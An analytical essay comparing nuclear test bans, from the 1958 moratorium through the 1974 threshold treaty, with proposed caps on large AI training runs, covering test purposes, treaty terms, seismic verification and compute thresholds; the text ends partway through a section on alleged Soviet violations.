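# Nuclear test bans as a guide to capping large AI experiments

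## What a nuclear test and a large training run tell their makers

Nuclear test bans are agreements in which governments give up some or all experimental nuclear explosions. The 1963 treaty drove American and Soviet tests underground, later treaties limited the size of tests, and the 1996 treaty forbids all of them. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence now want a comparable limit on the largest training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Both policies raise the question of whether technical progress stops, slows down or moves to other methods when governments forbid the largest experiments in a field.

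The comparison between nuclear test bans and caps on AI experiments depends largely on what a large experiment teaches that a small one cannot. A nuclear test is a deliberate explosion powered by a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. Its yield is the energy it releases, given in tons, kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons) of TNT equivalent. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, and the largest American test, at Bikini Atoll in 1954, yielded 15 megatons.

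### How a two-stage warhead works

Modern warheads combine fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as plutonium and uranium, with fusion, the joining of light ones such as hydrogen. Ordinary high explosive first squeezes the plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction can grow in it. In less than a millionth of a second, the reaction releases so much energy that the material flies apart and the fission stops.

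Boosting gets more energy from the same fission fuel. Designers put a small amount of deuterium and tritium gas, both heavy forms of hydrogen, inside the fission stage, and the heat of the early explosion makes the gas fuse. The fusion adds little energy of its own, but it releases neutrons that split many more of the heavy atoms. The United States first tested boosting in 1951, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Technology of Nuclear Weapons*, and demonstrated the two-stage design a year later. In that design, X-rays from the fission stage, called the primary, compress a separate stage, the secondary, which holds fusion fuel and supplies most of the yield.

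Each step in a nuclear weapon's firing sequence, from the firing of the high explosive to the burning of the secondary, works properly only if the step before it has gone nearly right. In *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, the physicist Richard Garwin (1997) examined which steps engineers can check without a nuclear explosion. They can check most of the weapon's parts. They can fire the detonators, cut up samples of the explosive, and drop a bomb or launch a missile with an inert warhead and follow it up to the moment when the explosive would go off. But high explosive alone cannot reach the pressures and temperatures inside a working warhead, and lasers reach only part of that range, in very small samples.

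Only a full explosion showed whether the primary and secondary worked together, in sequence and at full size. The two central measurements were how efficiently the primary boosted and how much of its radiation reached the secondary, according to Goodwin in *Nuclear Weapons Technology 101*, a 2021 primer from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two American laboratories that design warheads.

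### What the tests were for

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists 1,054 American tests between July 1945 and September 1992, including 28 joint tests with the United Kingdom. Some tests set off several devices at once, for a total of 1,149 detonations. By main purpose, the department classifies 890 detonations as "weapons related", 100 as studies of weapon effects and 88 as safety experiments. The other 71 were the British tests, trials of peaceful uses and a few explosions that helped seismologists learn to detect other countries' tests.

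The "weapons related" category covers several kinds of work. Most of it was for developing new designs. American designers typically used about six tests for each new model, by Garwin's figures, and French designers reportedly used about 22. Much of this work was exploratory. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), only a small fraction of the tested designs exactly matched a warhead that entered the arsenal. Other tests were not tied to a particular warhead. They measured how materials behave under extreme compression, or tried out ideas such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion.

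Tests did less to establish reliability, the purpose outsiders most often have in mind, than one might expect. In the last decade of American testing, the laboratories exploded one warhead type from the stockpile each year, almost always using a newly made unit. These were officially called "stockpile confidence tests", but the Academy's committee thought "production verification" a better name. The tests showed that the first units off the line worked as an integrated whole. They revealed little about ageing, and there were far too few of them to estimate a failure rate, so the laboratories relied on taking warheads apart and inspecting them. Designers also never tested a warhead across every condition the military specified. They tested a few marginal cases, such as extreme cold or very old tritium, and used computer codes for the conditions in between, often on machines that were primitive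 by later standards. Simulation was thus part of weapon design well before any ban made it a substitute for testing.

Safety experiments checked what would happen in an accident. A bullet or a crash might set off a weapon's high explosive at a single point, and American rules require the chance that this produces a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT to be no more than one in a million. Garwin points out that the experiment doesn't need to be repeated once a design has passed. Effects tests exposed military equipment to a nuclear explosion. In one, Diamond Sculls in 1972, radiation traveled 2,000 feet through a pipe inside a Nevada mesa to chambers containing experiments, and fast-closing doors stopped the debris behind it.

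A test ban hinders the design of new warheads more than the other kinds of work, because each new design has to be shown again to work as a whole. Safety results stay valid as long as the design stays the same, and inspection continues as before.

### What the treaties banned and what they left

Four treaties narrowed the range of permitted explosions.

| Treaty | Signed | What it banned | What remained allowed | In force? |
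|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in the oceans and in space | Underground tests, with no limit on yield | Since October 1963 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Underground weapon tests up to 150 kilotons | Since December 1990 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | Individual peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons | Smaller peaceful explosions | Since December 1990 |
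| Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | All nuclear explosions, military or peaceful | Simulation, subcritical experiments, laboratory fusion | No, as of 2015 |

The 1996 treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Garwin reads its negotiating history as permitting no nuclear yield, down to the milligram, a reading known as the zero-yield standard. The standard allows subcritical experiments, which shock plutonium or uranium with high explosive but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. It bans hydronuclear experiments, in which a very brief chain reaction produces a very small yield.

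It is less clear how far the treaty binds a country that has signed but not ratified it. In 2002 the Academy's committee held that signing alone barred the United States from testing until a president formally gave up on ratification, but in 2015 the Department of Energy called the treaty not legally binding. The United States had already stopped testing in 1992 under a moratorium, a promise not to test that rests on national policy rather than on a treaty in force.

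### What a training run is

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, and a training run adjusts them step by step as the model works through a body of data. This arithmetic is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. A run's total FLOP is the amount of computation it used, often called its compute. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second would be the car's speed. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 FLOP per second would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

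Regulators like training compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before a run, others can check it afterwards, and models trained with more of it tend to perform better, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. Pistillo and colleagues add that capabilities sometimes jump unexpectedly, and they treat compute as only a rough guide to danger.

Before the training run that produces a finished product, researchers make many smaller runs to compare model designs, data mixtures and training settings, then test the best choices in larger runs. The computation used for these earlier runs is called experiment compute. Like a full nuclear test, the final run shows whether choices that worked separately and at small scale still work together at full scale.

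A nuclear test destroys the device and leaves measurements, whereas a final training run also leaves the model itself, which the company can sell the following month. A test ban therefore deprives governments of knowledge but leaves them free to build more warheads of a type they have already tested. A ban on large runs deprives companies of both the knowledge and the product, so even a company that had nothing to learn from its next large run would be affected immediately.

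Research runs serve mainly to find better methods. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the computation needed for a given level of capability. If a run uses C FLOP and its methods have efficiency A, with A = 1 in the year a limit takes effect, the run is worth A × C in that year's FLOP. If A doubles every year (a figure chosen for ease of arithmetic), then after three years a run of 10^26 FLOP matches what 8 × 10^26 would have achieved at the start. A limit on C does not directly affect A, but it may slow A's growth, because researchers raise A by running experiments and the limit rules out the largest ones. The main dispute about such AI limits is how much they would slow it.

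### A cap on each run and a cap on the total

Pistillo and colleagues describe compute thresholds that trigger duties for developers but don't limit the size of training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act also has a threshold that triggers extra duties. A training-compute cap would forbid any run above the limit.

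Such a cap can apply to each run or to a laboratory's total computation, with different effects on research. Suppose a laboratory can use 10^27 FLOP a year. Under a per-run cap of 10^26, it could still use the whole amount, on ten runs at the limit or a thousand runs of 10^24. It might even do more research than before, since computation reserved for one giant run would be free for experiments. If the law instead limited the laboratory to 10^26 FLOP a year in total, it would lose nine tenths of its computation, and every large run would leave less for small experiments.

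The 1974 treaty was a per-run limit. It capped the yield of each explosion but not the number of explosions, and from 1977 to 1987 the United States carried out 14 to 20 tests a year, not counting those it shared with Britain.

A limit on each experiment also needs a rule for what counts as one experiment. The 1990 protocols to the 1974 treaty treat several underground explosions as a single test if they occur within a tenth of a second of one another and inside a circle two kilometres across. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, needed a similar rule for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Its final version covered a fine-tuned model separately if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than ten million dollars. A cap on total computation avoids part of this problem, because splitting a run in two would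 not evade the cap, but inspectors would then have to account for everything a laboratory computes.

### Halting, slowing and displacement

A ban on large experiments can halt, slow or displace a line of technical work. It halts the work if progress stops for as long as the ban holds and no permitted method takes over. It slows the work if progress continues but takes longer, costs more or leaves designers less sure of the result. It displaces the work if progress moves to another kind of experiment that the ban allows, so the field keeps improving. One ban can have all three effects on different parts of the same field.

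Garwin expected the 1996 treaty to prevent states from developing radically new weapons such as the X-ray laser. He thought they could still design and even build new two-stage warheads within their existing experience, but without full confidence in them. The Academy's committee likewise accepted that a ban would prevent the United States from certifying new designs with the confidence it had in its existing warheads. Garwin also said that laboratories were already investing heavily in computers and in X-ray pictures of implosions that involve no nuclear yield.

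Goodwin disagrees with both. He wrote in 2021 that simulation calibrated on the old tests, together with implosion experiments on stand-in materials, had made it possible to design new weapons without nuclear testing. His laboratory runs part of the programme he praises, which is a reason for caution, but he had about twenty more years of results to judge by than the committee did.

Telling these outcomes apart requires a guess about what would have happened without the ban, which is hard to make in the nuclear case. According to the Academy's committee, yield and yield for a given weight rose rapidly for two decades after 1945, then levelled off in the 1970s and early 1980s as the designs that the armed services wanted approached physical limits. By 1992 the services had no requirement for a new warhead that needed testing. If warhead performance stayed flat after that, the ban may have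 had little to do with it. Computers would also have become faster without the ban, so some of the growth in simulation would have happened anyway.

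## The 1958 moratorium and the 1963 treaty

The first pause in nuclear testing gives some evidence of what a ban prevents, because when the Americans resumed testing, they found out what they had missed. American, Soviet and British laboratories stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 and started again almost three years later.

### Fallout and the decision to stop

Public pressure for a ban was mostly about fallout, the radioactive dust that explosions in the open air scatter over large areas. The three nuclear powers held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary. The best-known case of fallout came from the 1954 Bravo test at Bikini, which yielded 15 megatons when its designers had expected 8. The fallout made about 5,000 square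 miles dangerous to human life and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts about radioactive strontium in food. In 2001 American government researchers tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

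Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, and senior Pentagon officials argued that the country needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told President Eisenhower that a ban inspectors could verify would preserve the American lead, because it expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of that year. The same month the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests.

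Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out how to police a ban. They estimated that a network of 170 monitoring posts would detect any atmospheric test of a kiloton or more and nine in ten underground tests of at least five kilotons, as Burr and Montford recount. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

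All three countries hurried to test before the deadline. *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table by Fedchenko and Ferm Hellgren for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists 77 American tests in 1958, up from 32 the year before, and 34 Soviet tests, up from 16. The laboratories evidently did some of their work early instead of giving it up. Soviet tests continued until 3 November, and then both countries stopped.

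No treaty required the pause. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied in January 1960 that his country would not test unless the West did, and this informal arrangement extended the pause to 34 months.

### What the laboratories did during the pause

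Eisenhower's moratorium covered nuclear explosions but not weapons research. The fullest account of that research at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory is the laboratory's own short history, *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987). *Hydronuclear Experiments* is about the danger that an accident could cause a nuclear explosion, which is what safety tests check for. Builders of early bombs avoided this danger by keeping the nuclear material partly or wholly apart from the explosive until use. Boosted primaries were smaller and their parts were harder to keep apart, so they had to be safe when fully assembled.

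Designers could not yet calculate whether a primary was safe, so they tested it. More than a third of the 29 tests that Los Alamos ran on boosted designs from 1955 to 1957 were safety tests. The last series before the deadline, in September and October 1958, dealt almost entirely with safety and produced puzzling results.

With no new tests to prepare, the designers had time to go back over the old data. In June 1959 Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer reported that safety seemed to depend heavily on exactly where the explosive first went off. A weapon that had passed its safety test might therefore be unsafe if an accident set off the explosive at a different point. This cast doubt on four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958, and the military stopped some production and tightened its handling rules.

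Ordinarily the laboratory would have redesigned the weapons and tested them again, but instead it proposed hydronuclear experiments. In these, staff fired a weapon's high explosive around far less nuclear material than a full nuclear explosion needs, then raised the amount in small steps and stopped below an agreed energy limit. Eisenhower approved the plan, and the laboratory's director was told that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. The work stayed secret, and few outsiders knew of it before Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, mentioned it in a 1976 memoir.

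Los Alamos fired the first experiment on 12 January 1960 and carried out 35, the early ones 50 to 100 feet underground. The Livermore laboratory carried out a smaller number in Nevada. The commission had told Eisenhower that no yield would exceed one pound of TNT equivalent. The largest yield at Los Alamos was four tenths of a pound, and most were a hundredth of a pound or less. Only a few experiments reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, and those are the ones that would be in dispute under the later zero-yield standard.

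The results were useful but depended on luck. The experiments confirmed that a safer version of one weapon in the stockpile would work as hoped. Los Alamos happened to have tested that version at full yield before the pause, so the military could modify its weapons at once. Some years later an American bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain, and the high explosive in one of its bombs detonated, scattering plutonium but producing no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimated that the chance of a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times higher without the modification.

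A second weapon, not yet in production, had no tested alternative. Designers knew from the experiments what a safe version would look like, but they didn't know its yield, so the weapon had to wait until testing resumed. It then took a long series of tests to reach a design that was both safe and powerful enough, and those tests also revealed unforeseen reliability problems in the stockpile.

The small experiments could not have found these problems because boosting starts only after the chain reaction has released a good deal of energy, and a hydronuclear experiment ends long before that. Thorn and Westervelt conclude that such experiments contribute essentially nothing to new boosted designs, though they keep a few people in practice. Even keeping people in practice was difficult, and within a year of the last test, much of the laboratory's testing staff had moved to other jobs.

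Thorn and Westervelt's main lesson was that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble during a moratorium. Their laboratory was still testing when they wrote, and the lesson was also an argument against a ban. Their account gives a more mixed picture. Designers found the flaw in 1959 partly because the pause gave them time to look for it, and in the rush of 1958 they had let weapons into service that they wrongly believed were safe. Safety work continued with another kind of experiment, but development of boosted primaries nearly stopped.

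### The return to testing

On 31 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing, and it did so the next day. In his foreword to Ogle (1985), *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, John Foster counted 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. Fedchenko and Ferm Hellgren, using Russian government data, list 59 Soviet tests in 1961. The largest, on 30 October, yielded about 50 megatons by the usual estimate and 63 by Foster's.

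Foster saw signs of careful preparation in the Soviet series, and its pace supports his view. A country that sets off dozens of devices in two months must have built many of them, and prepared its sites and instruments, while the pause was in force. President Kennedy complained that the Soviets had prepared to test while they were negotiating. He had ordered preparations too, in July 1961, but for tests no earlier than 1962. A panel of scientists had advised him that summer that resuming was not urgent, since the United States would keep some technical superiority for a time without testing.

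The United States was much less ready than the Soviet Union to resume testing in the autumn of 1961, having dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. Kennedy wanted his first test to be larger than the first Soviet one, which American officials put at 100 to 150 kilotons, but the underground shot on 15 September yielded 2.6 kilotons. American atmospheric tests did not begin until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones. Foster called the return to testing technically agonising and very costly.

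The pause also shaped what the Americans tested, because it had left them with a backlog of safety and reliability work. They also wanted to respond to the new Soviet tests. When Kennedy met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in December 1961, their experts agreed that the United States was still ahead overall, but warned that the Soviets could gain the advantage in two or three years, above all in missile defence, if American atmospheric testing did not resume. The main Pacific series, Operation Dominic, consisted of 31 tests with a combined yield of 34,640 kilotons, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, which lists nine high-altitude firings separately. In 1962 the United States carried out 96 tests, more than in any other year.

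From 1959 to 1962, including the pause, the Soviet Union conducted 138 tests, up from 65 in the previous four years. Within sixteen months of resuming, it had made up the number of tests it missed during the moratorium. The American total fell from 145 to 106, and much of that drop came about because the United States was slow to restart testing.

### Three inspections or seven

Kennedy still wanted a treaty that banned all tests, largely because he feared that 15 or more countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The obstacle was underground testing, because seismic stations of the time could often detect a tremor but not tell whether it came from an explosion or a small earthquake.

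The United States overestimated how many small earthquakes in the Soviet Union could be mistaken for bomb tests. Data from the last 1958 tests led the Air Force office that tracked foreign tests to conclude that these earthquakes were far more common than the Geneva scientists had assumed. Soviet delegates correctly rejected the figures, but the Air Force work was so secret that the error took years to find. By 1962 an American research programme called Vela had shown that there were fewer such earthquakes than the United States had claimed.

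Opponents of a ban also argued that a country could cheat by muffling its underground tests. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that an explosion inside a large cavity would send out a much weaker seismic signal. In 1959 a review panel found the theory sound but doubted that it was practical, since hiding a ten-kiloton test would take a hole of about a million cubic metres. Even so, Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that a 100-kiloton test might in theory look like one of half a kiloton, and Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

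On-site inspections were meant to check events that the instruments could not identify. In 1960 American officials proposed to visit 20 percent of the unidentified events above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, roughly the signal of a 20-kiloton explosion. That came to about 20 visits a year, which implies about 100 unidentified events a year.

If inspectors choose among 100 events at random and a cheating country makes five secret tests, 20 visits give them a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, of reaching at least one test. Seven visits give about 30 percent, and three about 14 percent. If there are only 50 events, three visits give about 27 percent, nearly as good as seven among 100. The estimate of Soviet earthquakes therefore mattered about as much as the quota. Intelligence could improve the odds by pointing inspectors to the most likely sites. But Harold Brown, a science adviser to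 the American delegation, thought that even a visit to the right place had only a very small chance of finding proof.

The two sides' offers moved closer together but never met. The Soviets offered three inspections a year in July 1960, withdrew the offer in late 1961 and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. The United States lowered its request from 20 to 12, and then to between eight and ten. By early 1963 it was asking for seven, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article that draws lessons from the episode for AI agreements. Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiators to settle for five.

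Daley argues that neither three nor seven came from seismology, and that each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. That is fair for the final figures, but the original 20 came from a sampling calculation. Burr and Montford think that other problems would have blocked a treaty even with a compromise on the number, because the two sides had not agreed on how inspectors would work. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, and later admitted in his memoirs that they would have seen how weak his position was. He had some grounds for suspicion, since American officials from Eisenhower down had valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, saw a ban on even the smallest tests as an invitation to cheat.

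### What the treaty banned and what it allowed

A ban that allowed underground tests needed no inspectors. John McCone, who followed Strauss as head of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested one in January 1959, but the secretary of state rejected it as politically impossible. By August 1962 it was the official American fallback. Khrushchev called for such a treaty in a speech on 2 July 1963, and when talks opened in Moscow on 15 July he took back every concession he had made on inspection. The negotiators finished the text within ten days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a history of the negotiations.

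The treaty allows underground explosions only if no radioactive debris falls outside the borders of the country that sets them off. It bans both weapon tests and "other nuclear explosions" in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so peaceful explosions are banned there too. The Atomic Energy Commission had hoped to dig canals with nuclear charges, but the negotiators dropped a clause that would have allowed this. Any member may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

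Fedchenko and Ferm Hellgren's counts show how testing changed. The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests, and the American figures leave out joint tests with Britain.

| Year | US, atmosphere | US, underground | USSR, atmosphere | USSR, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1955 | 17 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 1956 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
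| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |

The four American atmospheric tests of 1963 are probably the Roller Coaster experiments, which the Department of Energy lists as having zero yield. The United States conducted 151 tests in the five years up to 1958 and 229 in the five years from 1964. The Soviet Union conducted 75 in each period.

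### The price of ratification

The Joint Chiefs could have sunk the treaty in the Senate. In April 1963 they had told the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that superiority required an energetic test programme in every environment. In August they accepted the treaty with four safeguards:

- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests
- well-maintained weapons laboratories, to assure steady progress in weapons technology
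- readiness to resume atmospheric testing if national security required it
- better means of monitoring other countries' nuclear activities

Carl Kaysen, a Kennedy aide, later called this a high price. It also committed the government to continued progress in weapon design as a condition of the ban. Time reported that McCone, by then head of the Central Intelligence Agency, was among those who testified for the treaty.

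The government kept its promises. It carried out 38 to 56 underground tests a year from 1964 to 1968, as the table shows. To stay ready for atmospheric testing, it maintained ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff in Nevada, Hawaii and on Johnston Island until Congress ended the programme in 1993. Burr and Montford put the total cost at between 1.6 and 3 billion dollars. The money may have bought less readiness than it seemed to. Foster wrote in 1985 that underground testing sustained only a small fraction of the skills that atmospheric tests would need.

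### Less fallout, but how much less progress?

Many accounts describe the treaty as a public health measure that did little to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford go further, saying the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground testing routine.

There is strong evidence that the treaty reduced fallout. American and Soviet atmospheric tests fell from 117 in 1962 to none after 1963. According to the United Nations, underground tests that stay sealed release negligible fallout by comparison, although some leak. France and China refused to sign the treaty and together conducted 69 atmospheric tests after 1963, the last by China in 1980.

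The closest thing to a forecast about weapon design came in mid-1962, when McNamara told Kennedy that a ban on all tests would slow the growth of yield for a given weight, whereas a ban on atmospheric tests would let American work continue underground. His prediction about underground testing proved correct. The National Academy of Sciences' committee found that yield for a given weight kept rising until the 1970s. Designers could still fire a complete two-stage device underground and measure how its stages worked together. But some of this progress drew on earlier work. Thorn and Westervelt note that the key tests behind later multiple-warhead missiles and cruise missiles took place before the 1958 pause.

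In practice, the treaty did keep designers from testing very large explosions. It set no limit on underground yield, but a blast of tens of megatons would have been extremely hard to contain. The largest test in the four American series from 1963 to 1967 yielded 870 kilotons, while the largest in Dominic yielded 8,300. The 172 tests in those four series together released about a seventh as much energy as Dominic. The Joint Chiefs counted the Soviet lead in high-yield weapons as a disadvantage of the treaty, but it is doubtful how much this mattered. Soviet officials had wanted a 100-megaton weapon, and the physicist Edward Teller and Air Force advisers had suggested studying yields of up to 1,000 megatons, but by 1963 the trend in American warheads was toward smaller and lighter ones.

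The loss of some effects tests was more serious. The 1962 series had included high-altitude explosions, an underwater test of an anti-submarine weapon, and the launch of a Polaris missile with a live warhead. After 1963 engineers could expose equipment to radiation in tunnels, as in the Diamond Sculls test, but they could not set off a bomb at high altitude to measure its effect on radar or an incoming warhead. Designers of missile defences had to rely on data from 1962 and earlier.

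The treaty also affected the two countries unequally. The United States had conducted 57 underground tests in 1962, more than it conducted in the atmosphere that year, while the Soviet Union had conducted only two underground tests in its history. McNamara told the West German chancellor that the treaty would leave the United States with nuclear technology the Soviets could never obtain, though he was partly trying to win over an angry ally. The Soviet Union conducted no tests in 1963 and nine in 1964. By 1966 it was conducting 18 a year, slightly more than its average before the moratorium.

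## The 1974 limit of 150 kilotons and how designers worked below it

Both superpowers tested underground after 1963, and on 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. It is the nuclear agreement most like a FLOP limit on AI training, because both set a numerical cap. Neither country had ratified the treaty by 1976, but each announced that year that it would observe the limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The limit depended on these announcements for more than 14 years, until the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990.

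### Choosing the number

The negotiators wrote the treaty in about three weeks and left the yield limit blank, as the Soviet delegate Roland Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*. Soviet weapons officials wanted a quota for each size of test, with roughly one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. The American delegation would not discuss numbers, and such a complex scheme would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. The delegates left the limit for their leaders to decide.

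Timerbaev heard the American account ten years later from a former deputy of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The American military wanted a limit of 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought that was too high and agreed with the Soviet foreign minister on 200. He then had Nixon propose 150 at the summit, and Brezhnev accepted.

General Ernest Graves, who dealt with the weapons laboratories for the American government, recalled in his oral history that the proposed limit had instead risen, from 50 kilotons to 150, after the laboratories objected that 50 would hamper the improvement of their designs. He argued that halving a warhead's weight for the same yield would allow a smaller, cheaper missile to carry it. The two recollections may describe different stages of the argument in Washington. In both, the people responsible for weapons wanted a higher limit than the people who wanted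 a treaty.

Graves also wanted 18 months before the limit took effect and extra money to finish the programmes that needed high-yield tests, and he got both. The laboratories had trouble completing the work in time, but he considered the effort a success overall. As in 1958, advance notice let the laboratories do some of the work before it was forbidden.

At Soviet insistence the treaty left out peaceful explosions, which the Soviet Union was using on gas fields and to make underground storage caverns. Nobody can tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test at a distance, so the exemption would have provided a way around the limit. The 1976 treaty, which took a year and a half to negotiate, prevented this by applying the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion. It allowed groups of explosions with a combined yield of up to 1.5 megatons, but the other country could send observers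 to any group with a combined yield above 150 kilotons.

### Testing part of the yield and calculating the rest

The limit barred designers from testing a warhead of more than 150 kilotons at full yield. They could still fire its primary alone, or a lower-yield version of the whole weapon, and calculate the full yield with computer codes. They could check the codes against records of the large tests held before 1976. High yields thus became another condition that designers calculated instead of testing.

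In *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (1987), von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, three critics of nuclear testing, found from public data that American tests from 1980 to 1984 clustered between 5 and 15 kilotons and near the 150-kiloton limit. Nearly 40 percent fell in the lower group, which they took to be mostly tests of primaries. They had no access to secret material, but reviewers who did had assured them that their basic conclusions were correct.

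In the 1980s, designers working within the limit developed the W87 warhead for the MX missile and the W88 for the Trident II submarine missile. Public estimates put the W87 at about 300 kilotons and the W88 at about 475, roughly two and three times the largest permitted test. The W87 had twice the yield of the original warhead on the Minuteman III missile it was replacing, according to *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, 1987), and the W88 had about ten times the yield of the warhead on the older Poseidon missile. The paper estimated that testing up to 150 kilotons let designers develop new types of warheads of up to about 500 kilotons.

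Officials expressed confidence in the high-yield weapons. In 1997 the directors of the two design laboratories answered a senator's questions in letters printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997). Bruce Tarter of Livermore wrote that his laboratory had kept "great confidence" in these weapons without testing them above 150 kilotons. He credited extensive high-yield testing before the treaty, a thorough scientific understanding of high yield, and the judgment of people who had designed and tested such weapons in that period. Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos described the limit as a restriction on "full-systems" testing that his programme had lived with. Neither director singled out the W87 or the W88 in these remarks, though both warheads were in the arsenal they certified that year.

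Tarter was also defending the plan to maintain warheads by simulation after 1992, and the experience with high yields helped his case. Nobody has exploded these warheads at full yield, so there is no direct measurement to check the calculated yields against.

But there is a good technical reason to believe him. Most of the reliability problems that the laboratories found in American warheads involved boosting, which takes place in the primary. Donald Westervelt of Los Alamos said in 1986 that laboratory experiments could not accurately predict how boosted devices would perform in a nuclear test. Designers could still test primaries at full power, because primaries yielded far less than 150 kilotons. The limit restricted testing of the later part of the explosion, which designers understood better.

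### Inferring a yield from a tremor

American officials had no doubt that they could detect Soviet tests near the 150-kiloton limit. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1976), a government fact sheet, said that both countries could tell such explosions from earthquakes. But they had to estimate a test's yield to know whether it exceeded the limit.

Seismologists measure the waves that an explosion sends through the earth and express their size as a magnitude, m, on a logarithmic scale like the one used for earthquakes. For underground explosions of Y kilotons in similar ground, magnitude follows a simple rule:

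m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

The slope, b, is the number of magnitude units that a tenfold increase in yield adds. Published studies of large explosions in hard rock put it near 0.75. The constant, a, depends on the rock around the explosion and the rock deep beneath the test site. An explosion in granite produces a different magnitude from an equal explosion in sedimentary rock. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the wave's energy, while the older, colder rock under the main Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan absorbs less.

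American scientists knew the yields of their own tests, so they could work out the constant for Nevada. If the same explosion registers 0.35 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan, which is close to the difference seismologists eventually accepted, using the Nevada constant there would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would appear to be about 440 kilotons. Even a tenth of a magnitude unit changes the estimate by about 36 percent.

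As a remedy, the treaty's protocol required each country to hand over the geology of its test areas and the yields, dates, depths and locations of two past explosions in each area. The other side could then calibrate its instruments. But the two governments were to exchange these data only when they exchanged ratification documents, so the Americans did not have them during the years of dispute.

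### The charge that the Soviets cheated

American estimates put a number of Soviet tests above the limit, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated it. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, set out the case that year. According to the paper, American officials had already halved their estimates to allow for the geology, but within a year the Soviets nearly doubled the size of their tests and the estimates were again well above 150 kilotons.

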